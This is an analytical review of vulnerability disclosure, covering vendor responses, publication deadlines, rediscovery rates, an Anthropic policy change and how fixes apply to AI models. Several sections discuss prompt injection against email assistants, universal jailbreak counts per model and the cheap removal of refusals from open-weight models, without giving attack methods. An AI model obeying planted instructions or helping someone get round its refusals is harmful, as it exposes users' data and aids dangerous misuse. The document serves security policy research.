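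Developers can acknowledge a vulnerability without fixing it. Wu and colleagues found that an extra check in the assistant could block the attack but that existing applications didn't perform it, which left users exposed. The disclosures also produced 16 CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for vulnerabilities, but an identifier doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed. When Boucher requested two for Trojan Source, the organisation that runs the scheme issued them the same day, apparently without judging whether the flaw was real. The identifiers still helped, because vendors paid more attention once the reports had them.

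| Case | What the researchers counted | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Source | Confirmed receipt | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| Trojan Source | Committed to a patch by publication | 9 of 19 | 47% |
| Bad Characters | Had acted by the 2022 talk | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Whisper Leak | Deployed a fix within five months | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| Email assistants: frameworks | Acknowledged the risk | 4 of 4 | 100% |
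| Email assistants: applications | Acknowledged the risk | 18 of 63 | 29% |

The shares measure different things, so they can't be used to rank vendors or show a trend over time. Confirming receipt takes little effort, while a formal acknowledgement means that someone has agreed there is a problem. Cattell and colleagues note that companies sometimes reject a report and then quietly address the issue, and van Hove and colleagues found no strong link between replying to their emails and solving the problem. Judging vendors by their replies can therefore underrate those that fix flaws without telling the reporter and overrate those that reply but don't fix them.

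### Reports that one company acted on

Some reports to a single company have also led to documented changes. In 2024, researchers showed that they could reconstruct parts of a chatbot's replies from encrypted traffic, a problem closely related to Whisper Leak. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, adopted the researchers' proposed defence and described it publicly that March. Two more examples are OpenAI's response to the model extraction attack by Carlini and colleagues and Cursor's patch for its prompt injection vulnerability.

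These companies each had something specific to change. Cloudflare changed how it sent replies, which didn't require retraining a model. The OpenAI and Cursor flaws threatened the companies' own property and their customers' computers, and vendors readily accept such threats as security problems. None of the three cases involved a model giving harmful answers to its user, so they provide little evidence about how developers handle jailbreaks.

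When one company fixes a vulnerability, others don't necessarily follow. Cloudflare's defence was public from March 2024, but OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding only after the Whisper Leak reports, 17 and 19 months later. The new report added evidence that the problem was broader than the first attack had suggested. It also brought the problem to each company's security team, which a competitor's blog post may not have done.

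Individual cases also give too favourable an impression of how developers respond, because researchers may be more likely to write about a report that led to a fix than one that got no reply. Nobody knows how many similar reports led to no fix.

A fix that follows a report might also have happened without it. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) describes 129 organisations whose systems researchers assessed from the outside. In March 2026, the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems had gone, at the same rate among organisations that had received a report and those that hadn't. Without that comparison, the researchers could have attributed every fix in the first group to their reports. The problems were conventional weaknesses, such as exposed databases, which routine maintenance can remove. Routine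 maintenance is less likely to remove a novel flaw in a model, so a report about one could make more difference.

### Whether vendors with policies respond better

No published study appears to link the text of AI vendors' disclosure policies to how quickly they respond to reports or fix flaws. Piao and colleagues compared policies with AI incidents and academic papers, not with repair times. Vendors keep most of the relevant dates private. Even for ordinary software, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 3,756 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation but no public record of when any of them was reported to the vendor or acknowledged. Only 590 had a patch date.

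The closest evidence comes from a study of Dutch municipalities by Van Hove and colleagues. In February 2023, they told 89 municipalities that outsiders could use a supplier's software to send email in the municipalities' names. They then used freedom of information requests to find out which had a disclosure policy, and 44 of the 88 that still existed did. After at least 90 days, just under 40% of the municipalities with a policy had solved the problem, compared with under 30% of those without.

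The paper concludes that having a policy improves response and resolution, but the sample is too small to be sure. With 44 municipalities in each group, the percentages correspond to about 17 repairs with a policy and 13 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The requests also covered policy documents in general, including drafts, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of publishing a policy.

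Vendor size could produce the same pattern. Large organisations are more likely to have a policy because they have lawyers and security staff to write one, and the security staff also fix flaws. Suppose 100 large vendors fix 60% of reported flaws and 100 small ones fix 20%, whether or not they have a policy. If 80 of the large vendors and 20 of the small ones have a policy, vendors with a policy will fix 52% of flaws and those without will fix 28%. That gap of 24 percentage points is more than twice the one in the Dutch study, even though the policy has no effect in this example. A fair comparison would need vendors with similar resources and similar flaws.

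Reports and inquiries may also lead organizations to adopt disclosure policies. Several municipalities had no policy until the information request prompted them to write one, and quite a few added a reporting page after hearing about the flaw. Anyone who looked only at the websites afterwards would have counted those municipalities as having had policies all along.

Some policies were of little practical use. One municipality linked to a form that no longer existed, another required reporters to log in with their national digital identity, and a third gave an email address that outsiders couldn't reach. Around the time of the reports, eleven municipalities requested the reporter's personal data from the national population register. A researcher who learned of this might hesitate to report again.

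A duty to fix the problem may matter more than a policy on receiving reports. In an earlier round, van Hove and colleagues got replies covering 16 of the 37 Dutch municipalities they emailed (43%), but only one reply to 48 emails to Belgian municipalities and provinces (2%). The Netherlands required public bodies to secure their email against this kind of forgery, and Belgium didn't. Other differences between the two countries may explain part of the gap.

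In the few known cases, AI vendors' responses don't consistently match their policies. Piao and colleagues found that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, among others, actively encourage AI reports, but of these four, McDonald and Bar Or name only Microsoft as having deployed a fix for Whisper Leak. Google and Anthropic already had some protection, so this isn't good evidence that their policies fail. The type of flaw also seems to matter. xAI fixed Whisper Leak within about two months but sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report that October.

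A published reporting route also doesn't guarantee that a developer will answer a report about a jailbreak. When Rivasseau (2026) reported one that spring, OpenAI replied within days, but Google didn't reply to either of two reports. Rivasseau got no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's reporting address, although one of the company's researchers agreed to pass the details on.

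## Whether publication deadlines speed up fixes

A researcher who gets no reply can still set a date for publication. In ordinary software, vendors patch a flaw sooner once it is public, and they usually meet the 90-day deadline set by Google's Project Zero team. But attackers also act sooner once a flaw is public, so a deadline helps users only if the vendor can meet it. Nobody seems to have measured how deadlines affect AI developers, and the software evidence doesn't apply well to jailbreaks, which may have no complete fix.

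### Why a date puts pressure on a vendor

A vendor saves money by fixing a flaw slowly, because its engineers can finish other work and take their time testing the patch. While the flaw is secret, the delay costs the vendor little, since any losses fall mostly on users, who don't know whom to blame. After publication, more attackers know about the flaw and customers ask why it hasn't been fixed. A vendor that expects publication on a fixed date therefore has a reason to fix the flaw before then.

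Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model this as a choice by two parties. A body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, chooses *T*, the time at which it will publish. The vendor then chooses *τ*, the time at which it will release a patch. In simplified form, the vendor minimises

*C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*)

Here *C* is the cost of producing the patch, which falls if the vendor takes longer. *L* is the users' expected loss from attacks, which grows with delay, and faster after publication. *λ* is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, for instance through lost customers. The public body wants to minimise *C* + *L*, the cost to everyone. Because *λ* is usually below 1, the vendor tends to patch later than is best for society, and the public body can correct this by publishing sooner.

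Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patch costs $1.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a patch in 20 days costs $80,000 and one in 80 days costs $20,000. Until the vendor releases the patch, users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, since a few attackers may know about it, and $20,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| Publication | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
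|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 80 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $36,000 | $45,000 | $81,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 18 | $89,000 | $168,000 | $257,000 |
| Immediately | Day 18 | $89,000 | $358,000 | $447,000 |

The 45-day deadline brings the patch forward by 35 days and lowers the total cost. With a 10-day deadline, the vendor misses the date rather than pay for a rushed patch, leaving users exposed for eight days. Immediate publication causes the largest losses, but a study that measured only patch speed would rank it joint first with the 10-day deadline.

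The vendor in this example will meet any deadline of 18 days or more, but a researcher setting a deadline doesn't know that number, which differs from flaw to flaw. Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving the vendor longer doesn't always produce a better patch.

### Publishing at once, on a date or never

Supporters of immediate publication don't trust vendors to act on private reports, and they want users to have the chance to protect themselves. A company that learns its email assistant obeys planted instructions can disconnect the assistant from its mailboxes the same day. In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, such workarounds are a reason to publish sooner, though they can also leave users who can't apply them worse off. The case for immediate publication is strongest when attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps victims from finding out.

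A fixed deadline gives the vendor time to prepare a patch without letting it postpone publication forever. It also saves the researcher from negotiating over each report. But it allows the same number of days for a one-line correction as for a complete redesign. Exceptions can deal with this, but a vendor that expects one will feel less pressure.

Open-ended secrecy is easier to defend than its reputation in the security field suggests. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection. They trace that objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. Secrecy is most useful when the vendor can't fix the flaw and few other people could find it.

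*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In the model, a vendor reveals a flaw by releasing an update, users decide whether the update is worth installing, and a hacker looks for flaws to exploit. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for unknown flaws easily. If searching is hard, the hacker may learn from the update about a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

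AI bounties that forbid publication without the company's consent set no limit on how long a flaw stays secret. The company may intend to consent once it has fixed the flaw, but the researcher can't hold it to a date.

### Patch speed in ordinary software

The main evidence on patch speed comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, and estimated how likely a vendor was to release a patch at any given moment. Once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch as before.

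An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. For example, if a vendor has a 2% chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day, half of such flaws will be patched within about 35 days. If publication raises that daily chance by 137%, half will be patched within about 15 days.

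The 2006 version also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source projects were quicker than other vendors, and that vendors were slower to patch flaws CERT/CC hadn't handled. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and that its analysis helped them. If so, a good intermediary can speed up a fix, as publication can.

These studies measure the effect of publication, which differs slightly from the effect of a deadline. CERT/CC already had a policy of publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, so vendors often knew that a "secret" flaw would be published. If a vendor hurried to patch a flaw on day 44, it would count as having patched in secret. Comparing published flaws with secret ones could therefore understate how much a deadline speeds up fixes.

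It could also be wrong in the other direction, because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyses the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The post suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches for privately disclosed flaws take 35% longer than patches for public ones.

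That conclusion looks doubtful, because a positive coefficient in this kind of statistical model normally means that the patch arrives sooner, and the post's coefficient for private disclosure is positive. In its estimates for a flaw of average severity, private disclosure is also associated with faster patches in 2001 and 2002 but slower ones in 2003. The post is an informal exercise and doesn't overturn the published result, but it shows how much that result depends on adjusting properly for severity and year.

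Competitors can create a similar pressure when they share a flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. It found that the time to patch depended both on rivals in the same market and on companies in other markets with the same flaw. One likely reason is that the first vendor to release a patch exposes the flaw in everyone else's product. The same could happen with a flaw that transfers between AI models, but only if rivals can see the first developer's fix, which they can't if that developer quietly adjusts a hosted model.

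### What attackers do after publication

Attackers respond to publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those given more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made the first attack more likely and helped attacks spread faster and to more targets. The total volume of attacks didn't change, but they came earlier. Earlier attacks can do more damage because fewer users will have installed a patch.

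The effect was larger in periods when researchers reported many vulnerabilities at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately target these periods, when defenders are overloaded. This is worrying for 2026, because maintainers are receiving huge numbers of reports produced with AI tools.

Two versions of another study covered private sales of vulnerabilities. Companies such as iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative buy them from researchers, pass them to vendors and protect their own customers in the meantime. The worry was that this protection might reveal the flaw to attackers, who can study a security product's updates to work out what it is blocking.

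Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, compared vulnerabilities that had come through a market with others, using 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from systems that watch companies' networks for traffic resembling a known attack. Of 13,249 vulnerabilities, only 345 had come through a market. Those 345 were just as likely as the others to be exploited eventually, but attackers took longer to start exploiting them and triggered fewer alerts. The 2012 journal version, published under the same title, also found fewer alerts, but it found a lower risk of exploitation as well.

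The change between the two versions makes the result on risk less certain than the results on speed and volume. The comparison also favours the markets, since according to the 2008 version, security professionals discover many of the other vulnerabilities only because attackers are already using them. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the flaws in each group rather than how researchers disclosed them.

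Secrecy doesn't prevent attacks by people who already know the flaw. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a vulnerability before anyone disclosed it. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

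Both the 312 days and the increase in attacks matter for deadlines. A few attackers can use a secret flaw for most of a year while its other potential victims know nothing about it, and attacks can multiply once many more attackers learn of it. The 100,000-fold increase is the maximum, though, and attackers had already found all 18 flaws worth using, so a typical vulnerability would probably see a much smaller rise.

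### Project Zero's record

Google's Project Zero, which looks for serious flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors, has the best-known deadline. Since 2014, it has generally given vendors 90 days. It later added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch, and it allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) lists 376 issues that Project Zero reported under the 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, of which vendors fixed 351, or 93%. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021.

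This is consistent with deadlines having a strong effect but doesn't prove it, because Project Zero didn't report a group of similar flaws without a deadline. Vendors may fix these flaws quickly because its reports are unusually thorough, or because they give more attention to Google than to an unknown researcher. They may also have become faster at patching in general. The average of 52 days is well inside the limit, which means many vendors either left themselves a margin or would have finished in that time anyway.

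Project Zero has also separated announcing a flaw from publishing its details. Since 2021, it has waited 30 days after a timely patch before releasing technical details, which gives users time to install the patch. In *Policy and Disclosure: 2025 Edition*, it announced a trial in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline date within a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details.

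The early notice is meant for companies that build on the affected product. They can prepare to pass on a patch, and their customers can ask them about it. A similar notice could help companies whose AI products run on another developer's model, since they may otherwise learn of a flaw only when it becomes public. Attackers can also use the notice to decide where to look, but knowing only that someone has found a flaw in a large product doesn't help them much.

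### When someone else finds the same flaw

The value of keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon someone else would find it. Waiting 90 days for a patch adds little risk if nobody else is likely to find the flaw for ten years, but if an attacker will probably find it next week, a long disclosure window mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

The two best-known estimates of how often vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered differ by a factor of about three. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 previously unknown vulnerabilities and the code to exploit them. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly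 in browsers and Android, and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study could observe. The RAND flaws belonged to a private group that wanted them to stay hidden, so they may have been harder to find than most. The RAND study also counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, so it missed anyone who found one and kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products with busy reporting programmes, where many researchers search the same code with similar tools and have a reason to report what they find. Neither study directly measured how often attackers rediscover a flaw, the number that matters most for setting a disclosure window.

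If the risk of rediscovery is the same every day, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a given number of days is 1 − exp(−daily rate × days), where exp is the exponential function. A 10% chance over a year corresponds to a daily rate of about 0.03%. The table compares several rates, the last of which is only illustrative.

| Risk of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
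|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% a year | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 1% a day | 26% | 36% | 59% |

If a vulnerability has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, cutting the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery within the window by less than two percentage points, compared with 33 points if the chance is 1% a day. The older estimates therefore give little reason to shorten a 90-day window, but a much higher rate would give a strong one.

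The risk that someone else finds the same flaw is probably not constant. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that for Android, someone else found about a fifth of the flaws within 90 days, far more than the 5% that a constant rate of 20% a year would produce. People often search the same product at the same time, perhaps because a new tool or technique has just appeared. A new AI model could have this effect on a larger scale, with thousands of people using it to search the same code in the week of its release. Much of the risk would then come in the first few days, and even a 30-day window would be too long to avoid it.

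AI services might also spread findings more directly. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who worried that companies train their models on users' conversations. A model could then help one user find a flaw that another user had discussed with it in confidence. Stanley raised two open questions: whether shorter periods of secrecy would help, and how long the information would take to resurface. He also suggested that maintainers avoid using AI to write patches for flaws that are still secret.

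### Anthropic's change from 90 days to 30 or 45

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would shorten its disclosure window because AI had made it more likely that someone else would find the same flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other parties' software and reports to the vendors or maintainers, but not flaws in Claude.

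| Step | Old policy | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Calling in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |

The new periods apply to flaws reported on or after 1 January. Anthropic will agree on a different schedule for flaws that vendors can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many products follow. The change also excludes flaws that AI has found but no person has reviewed.

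Anthropic gives two reasons. The first is that AI models can now help write patches, which the old norms assumed people would do at human speed. The second is that Anthropic is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, so a second finder is no longer as unlikely as the norms assumed. It gives no rate of rediscovery, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk is closer to 10% a year or 1% a day. Some of the extra finders may be defenders reporting the same bug, which adds to a maintainer's workload but doesn't endanger users.

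A shorter disclosure window helps mainly if it makes the maintainer work faster or lets users protect themselves without a patch. A higher rate of rediscovery isn't enough to justify one. Suppose a maintainer needs 60 days to write a patch whatever the deadline. With a 90-day window, the chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch is 1.7% if the rediscovery rate is 10% a year, and 45% if it is 1% a day. With a 30-day window, the flaw is public for 30 days before the patch arrives.

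It isn't clear that maintainers can work that fast. Even at Chrome, more than half of the 2026 fixes for bugs reported by outsiders would have missed a 30-day deadline. Volunteer projects have fewer people, and many were already struggling with the volume of reports. Anthropic acknowledges the pressure and promises to include a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible. It also promises to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending many findings to one project.

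AI can save maintainers some of this work. Walton relays suggestions from Anthropic that include using models to check reports, spot duplicates and draft patches. He adds that a project relying on AI this way needs very thorough tests, because people will be checking less of the work themselves. Many small projects don't have such tests, and a hasty patch can break the software or leave part of the flaw in place.

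Anthropic also admits that it has missed its own deadlines. It had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, contrary to its policy. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days before publishing. The delay may have been kind to overworked maintainers and safer for users. But vendors that have seen a 90-day deadline pass without consequences have less reason to believe a 30-day one, at least until Anthropic starts enforcing it.

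Anthropic also treats flaws in other people's software differently from flaws in its own. From January, its policy will normally give a vendor with a critical flaw 30 days before Anthropic publishes. A researcher who reports a critical flaw in Anthropic's systems through its public bounty must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing, and Anthropic has no deadline for giving it. Anthropic's arguments for speed apply just as well to this bounty, which covers ordinary infrastructure and code, though Anthropic could reasonably ask for longer to retrain a model.

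### Deadlines for jailbreaks

The evidence from software applies best to AI flaws in ordinary code, such as an email assistant that sends messages without asking the user. The developer can add a confirmation step by a deadline, the researcher can check it, and publishing the flaw before then would expose customers. Repairs to MCP servers took just over a month on average, so a deadline of 60 or 90 days would be realistic for most of them.

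A jailbreak may have no complete fix. In the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, this is like a patch that stays prohibitively expensive however long the developer takes. The developer will miss every deadline, and publishing the method only adds to the harm. Transluce partly avoids this problem by limiting its 60-day rule to flaws with a feasible technical fix.

A deadline could also encourage the wrong fix. A developer with 30 days may block only the reported wording, because a defence against the whole class of attacks might take months. A researcher who sets a deadline would therefore have to define in advance what counts as a fix. For example, the developer might have to bring the attack's success rate below 1% on a set of variants it hasn't seen.

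Developers may also feel less pressure from a deadline on jailbreaks. The harm falls mostly on third parties, so the developer bears a smaller share of it (*λ* is low) than when a prompt injection hurts its own customers. Bad publicity still hurts the developer, but less if the public has grown used to hearing about jailbreaks. A lone researcher's deadline is also less credible than Google's, because the researcher may have signed a non-disclosure agreement or may need an account that the developer can close.

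If a jailbreak combines tricks that are already public, as many of those found by Barton-Cooper and Gleave did, attackers learn little from its publication. A deadline then does little harm, but it also puts little pressure on the developer. Publishing a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed help with biological weapons is more dangerous, because one person could do great damage with it before the developer responds.

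For that kind of jailbreak, the researcher could follow Project Zero's example and announce the flaw without revealing the method. At the deadline, they could publish the model's name, the date of the report, the kind of safeguard that failed and how often it failed, but keep the prompt private until the developer had a robust defence. Customers and regulators would learn of the problem, and the developer would still face embarrassment. Attackers would learn only that a jailbreak exists, which most of them already assume.

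Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. It could be far higher than for software vulnerabilities, since anyone with a chatbot can look for jailbreaks and a small change of wording may be enough to find one. But measuring the rate requires identifying duplicates, which Google finds difficult, and counting only identical prompts would give a rate close to zero. Without an agreed definition of a duplicate, a developer can't use the formula to choose between a 30-day and a 90-day window.

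Users of installed software often take weeks to install a patch, and attackers use published details against those who haven't. The operator of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so a researcher has less reason to delay publishing after a fix. Anthropic's extra 30-day wait for technical details would be unnecessary if all users already had the protection and the same jailbreak didn't work on other companies' models. For models with public weights, old copies stay vulnerable whether researchers wait 30 days or 90.

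## Whether reporting and fixing reduce harm

Fixing a reported flaw reduces harm only if attackers can't easily turn to another flaw or another company's system. In software that people use for years, flaws probably become scarcer as developers fix them, but slowly. Developers replace AI models much sooner, so a fix keeps reducing harm only if it carries over to the next model. Some leading models have become far harder to jailbreak, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from outsiders' reports.

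### Attackers who switch to another flaw or system

Someone who wants a model's help with a dangerous task can use any jailbreak that works. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, counted how many were available on four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking.

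| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Even if xAI fixed 224 of the 448 jailbreaks in Grok, an attacker searching at random would spend only about $116 to find one, up from $58.

Attackers can also switch models. If Google made Gemini as robust as Claude, an attacker willing to use any of the four models could still break Grok for $58. If xAI improved Grok and Google did nothing, the cheapest option would cost $278. The lowest price would rise above $14,200 only if both companies acted. These figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and FAR.AI didn't test whether the models' answers would be useful to a real attacker. An attacker who needs the most capable model has fewer alternatives.

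Switching is less of a problem with prompt injection, because the attacker often wants a particular victim's data. If an email assistant starts asking for confirmation before it sends anything, its users are safer even if the attacker moves on to a rival's customers.

Attackers can also switch to models with public weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models and disable extra monitoring.

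Unsafe models also remain in use despite public warnings. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that a public database had flagged for problems such as running malicious code when someone loads them. Open-source projects on GitHub referred to 3,757 of the models, or 22%. The flagged models also appeared in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 deployed applications, and other developers had built 419 new models from them.

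The study measures exposure rather than harm, because a reference to a model in code doesn't mean that anyone has attacked the project. Some projects may have adopted a model before the warning appeared, and the study doesn't show how many developers stopped using a model because of a warning. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they extracted, that developers checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

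### Whether the supply of flaws runs out

The usual argument for finding flaws is that every fix leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. Rescorla (2004) questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He considered what happens when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody else knows about. The vendor releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw, and they attack users who haven't installed the patch. Rescorla calls the cost of these attacks *C*pub.

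If the researcher stays silent, there is no harm unless someone else finds the flaw, which has probability *p*. Rescorla assumes that this person will be an attacker, who exploits the flaw secretly at a cost of *C*priv until it becomes public, after which the cost *C*pub follows as before. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost only if

*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

Suppose public attacks would cost users $100,000 and secret ones $25,000. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

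Rescorla estimated the chance that someone else would find the same flaw from how quickly people found flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws, discoveries should slow down as they run out, and someone else will probably find any given flaw eventually. If the supply is practically endless, discoveries will continue at the same rate and two people will rarely find the same flaw.

He found no clear decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. The pooled data showed a decline with a half-life of roughly three years, but he warned that pooling exaggerates how fast flaws run out.

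Rescorla argued that even if attackers eventually find every flaw, later harm is preferable to harm now. Economists similarly discount future costs. With a discount rate of 3% a year, his pooled estimate implies that reporting is worthwhile only if a flaw costs at least 12% more when attackers find it first. With a 12% discount rate, the flaw must cost at least 52% more.

Rescorla thought such large differences were unlikely, partly because he had seen a claim that secret flaws become public after about a month. Bilge and Dumitraş later found an average of 312 days, which suggests that secret attacks do much more harm than he supposed. Thor Lancelot Simon also objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that researchers hadn't studied rediscovery enough to settle the question.

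Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found that flaws did become scarcer in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security. They followed it for 7.5 years and used its code history to work out when each flaw had entered. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported, 87 were present at the start of the study. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the older flaws by the end.

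The decline was slow. Half of the older flaws that people eventually reported went unreported for at least 2.6 years, and the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Rescorla had only about three years of data for two of his four systems, so he could easily have missed a similar decline. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had predicted a faster decline for OpenBSD, but he later added a note asking readers to use the slower estimate.

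Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. If researchers lost interest in OpenBSD's older code, reports would fall even if many flaws remained. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so it's hard to tell whether a count of fixes reflects how many flaws there are or how much effort goes into fixing them.

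A longer study supports the OpenBSD result. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code, so new code can add flaws while the old ones become fewer.

### Models that last only a few months

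Flaws became scarcer in OpenBSD because its developers kept most of the same code. At least 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years. AI developers may replace a model after six months. If people found its flaws at the same pace as OpenBSD's, half in 2.6 years, they would find only about an eighth of them in that time. People probably find jailbreaks faster, but the developer would still need to carry each fix over to the next model.

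Fixes to the software around a model, such as a confirmation step in an email assistant, can stay in place when the company changes the model. These fixes can accumulate, as they did in OpenBSD. Fixes to the model itself may not survive retraining unless the developer adds the reported failures to its training data or to the tests that each new model must pass. A developer that does neither may have to fix the same jailbreak repeatedly.

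Rescorla assumed that a fix reveals the flaw and that users are slow to install it. Under those assumptions, his argument would favour silence about models that will soon be withdrawn, because the flaw may disappear before an attacker finds it. He acknowledged that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it, which the operator of a hosted model can do for every user at once. *C*pub is then close to zero, and a private report is worthwhile even if rediscovery is unlikely.

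For models with public weights, his argument against publication is much stronger. Old copies stay vulnerable, so *C*pub may be high. The researcher can still report the flaw privately so that the developer avoids it in the next release.

### Recorded incidents and the reports vendors accept

Fixes also do little good if they address the wrong problems. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with what goes wrong in practice. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and linked about 320 of them to vendors in their survey. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems.

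Technical failures were common too. Security attacks and systems that lacked the ability or robustness for their task made up 29% of incidents, and privacy breaches another 11%. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave considerable attention to model theft and adversarial examples, but these accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

Comparing 41% with 5% overstates the gap in coverage, because the first is a share of incidents and the second is a share of vendors, most of which don't mention AI in their policies. A few large companies appear in many of the incidents, and OpenAI alone accounts for about a fifth of company mentions. If the companies with the most incidents accepted these reports, a small share of vendors could cover much of the harm. However, OpenAI declared misinformation out of scope, and it was the company mentioned most often in misinformation incidents.

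The database is also biased towards failures that people can see. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, and false political claims attract more attention than a stolen model or a quietly fixed data leak. If 100 content failures and 100 security failures occurred, and the database included 50 of the first and 10 of the second, content failures would make up 83% of its entries but only half of all failures. The database also gives every incident equal weight, so an embarrassing chatbot reply counts as much as a large data breach.

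If a new disclosure policy led researchers to publicise more failures, the database would grow, and systems could look less safe even as they became safer.

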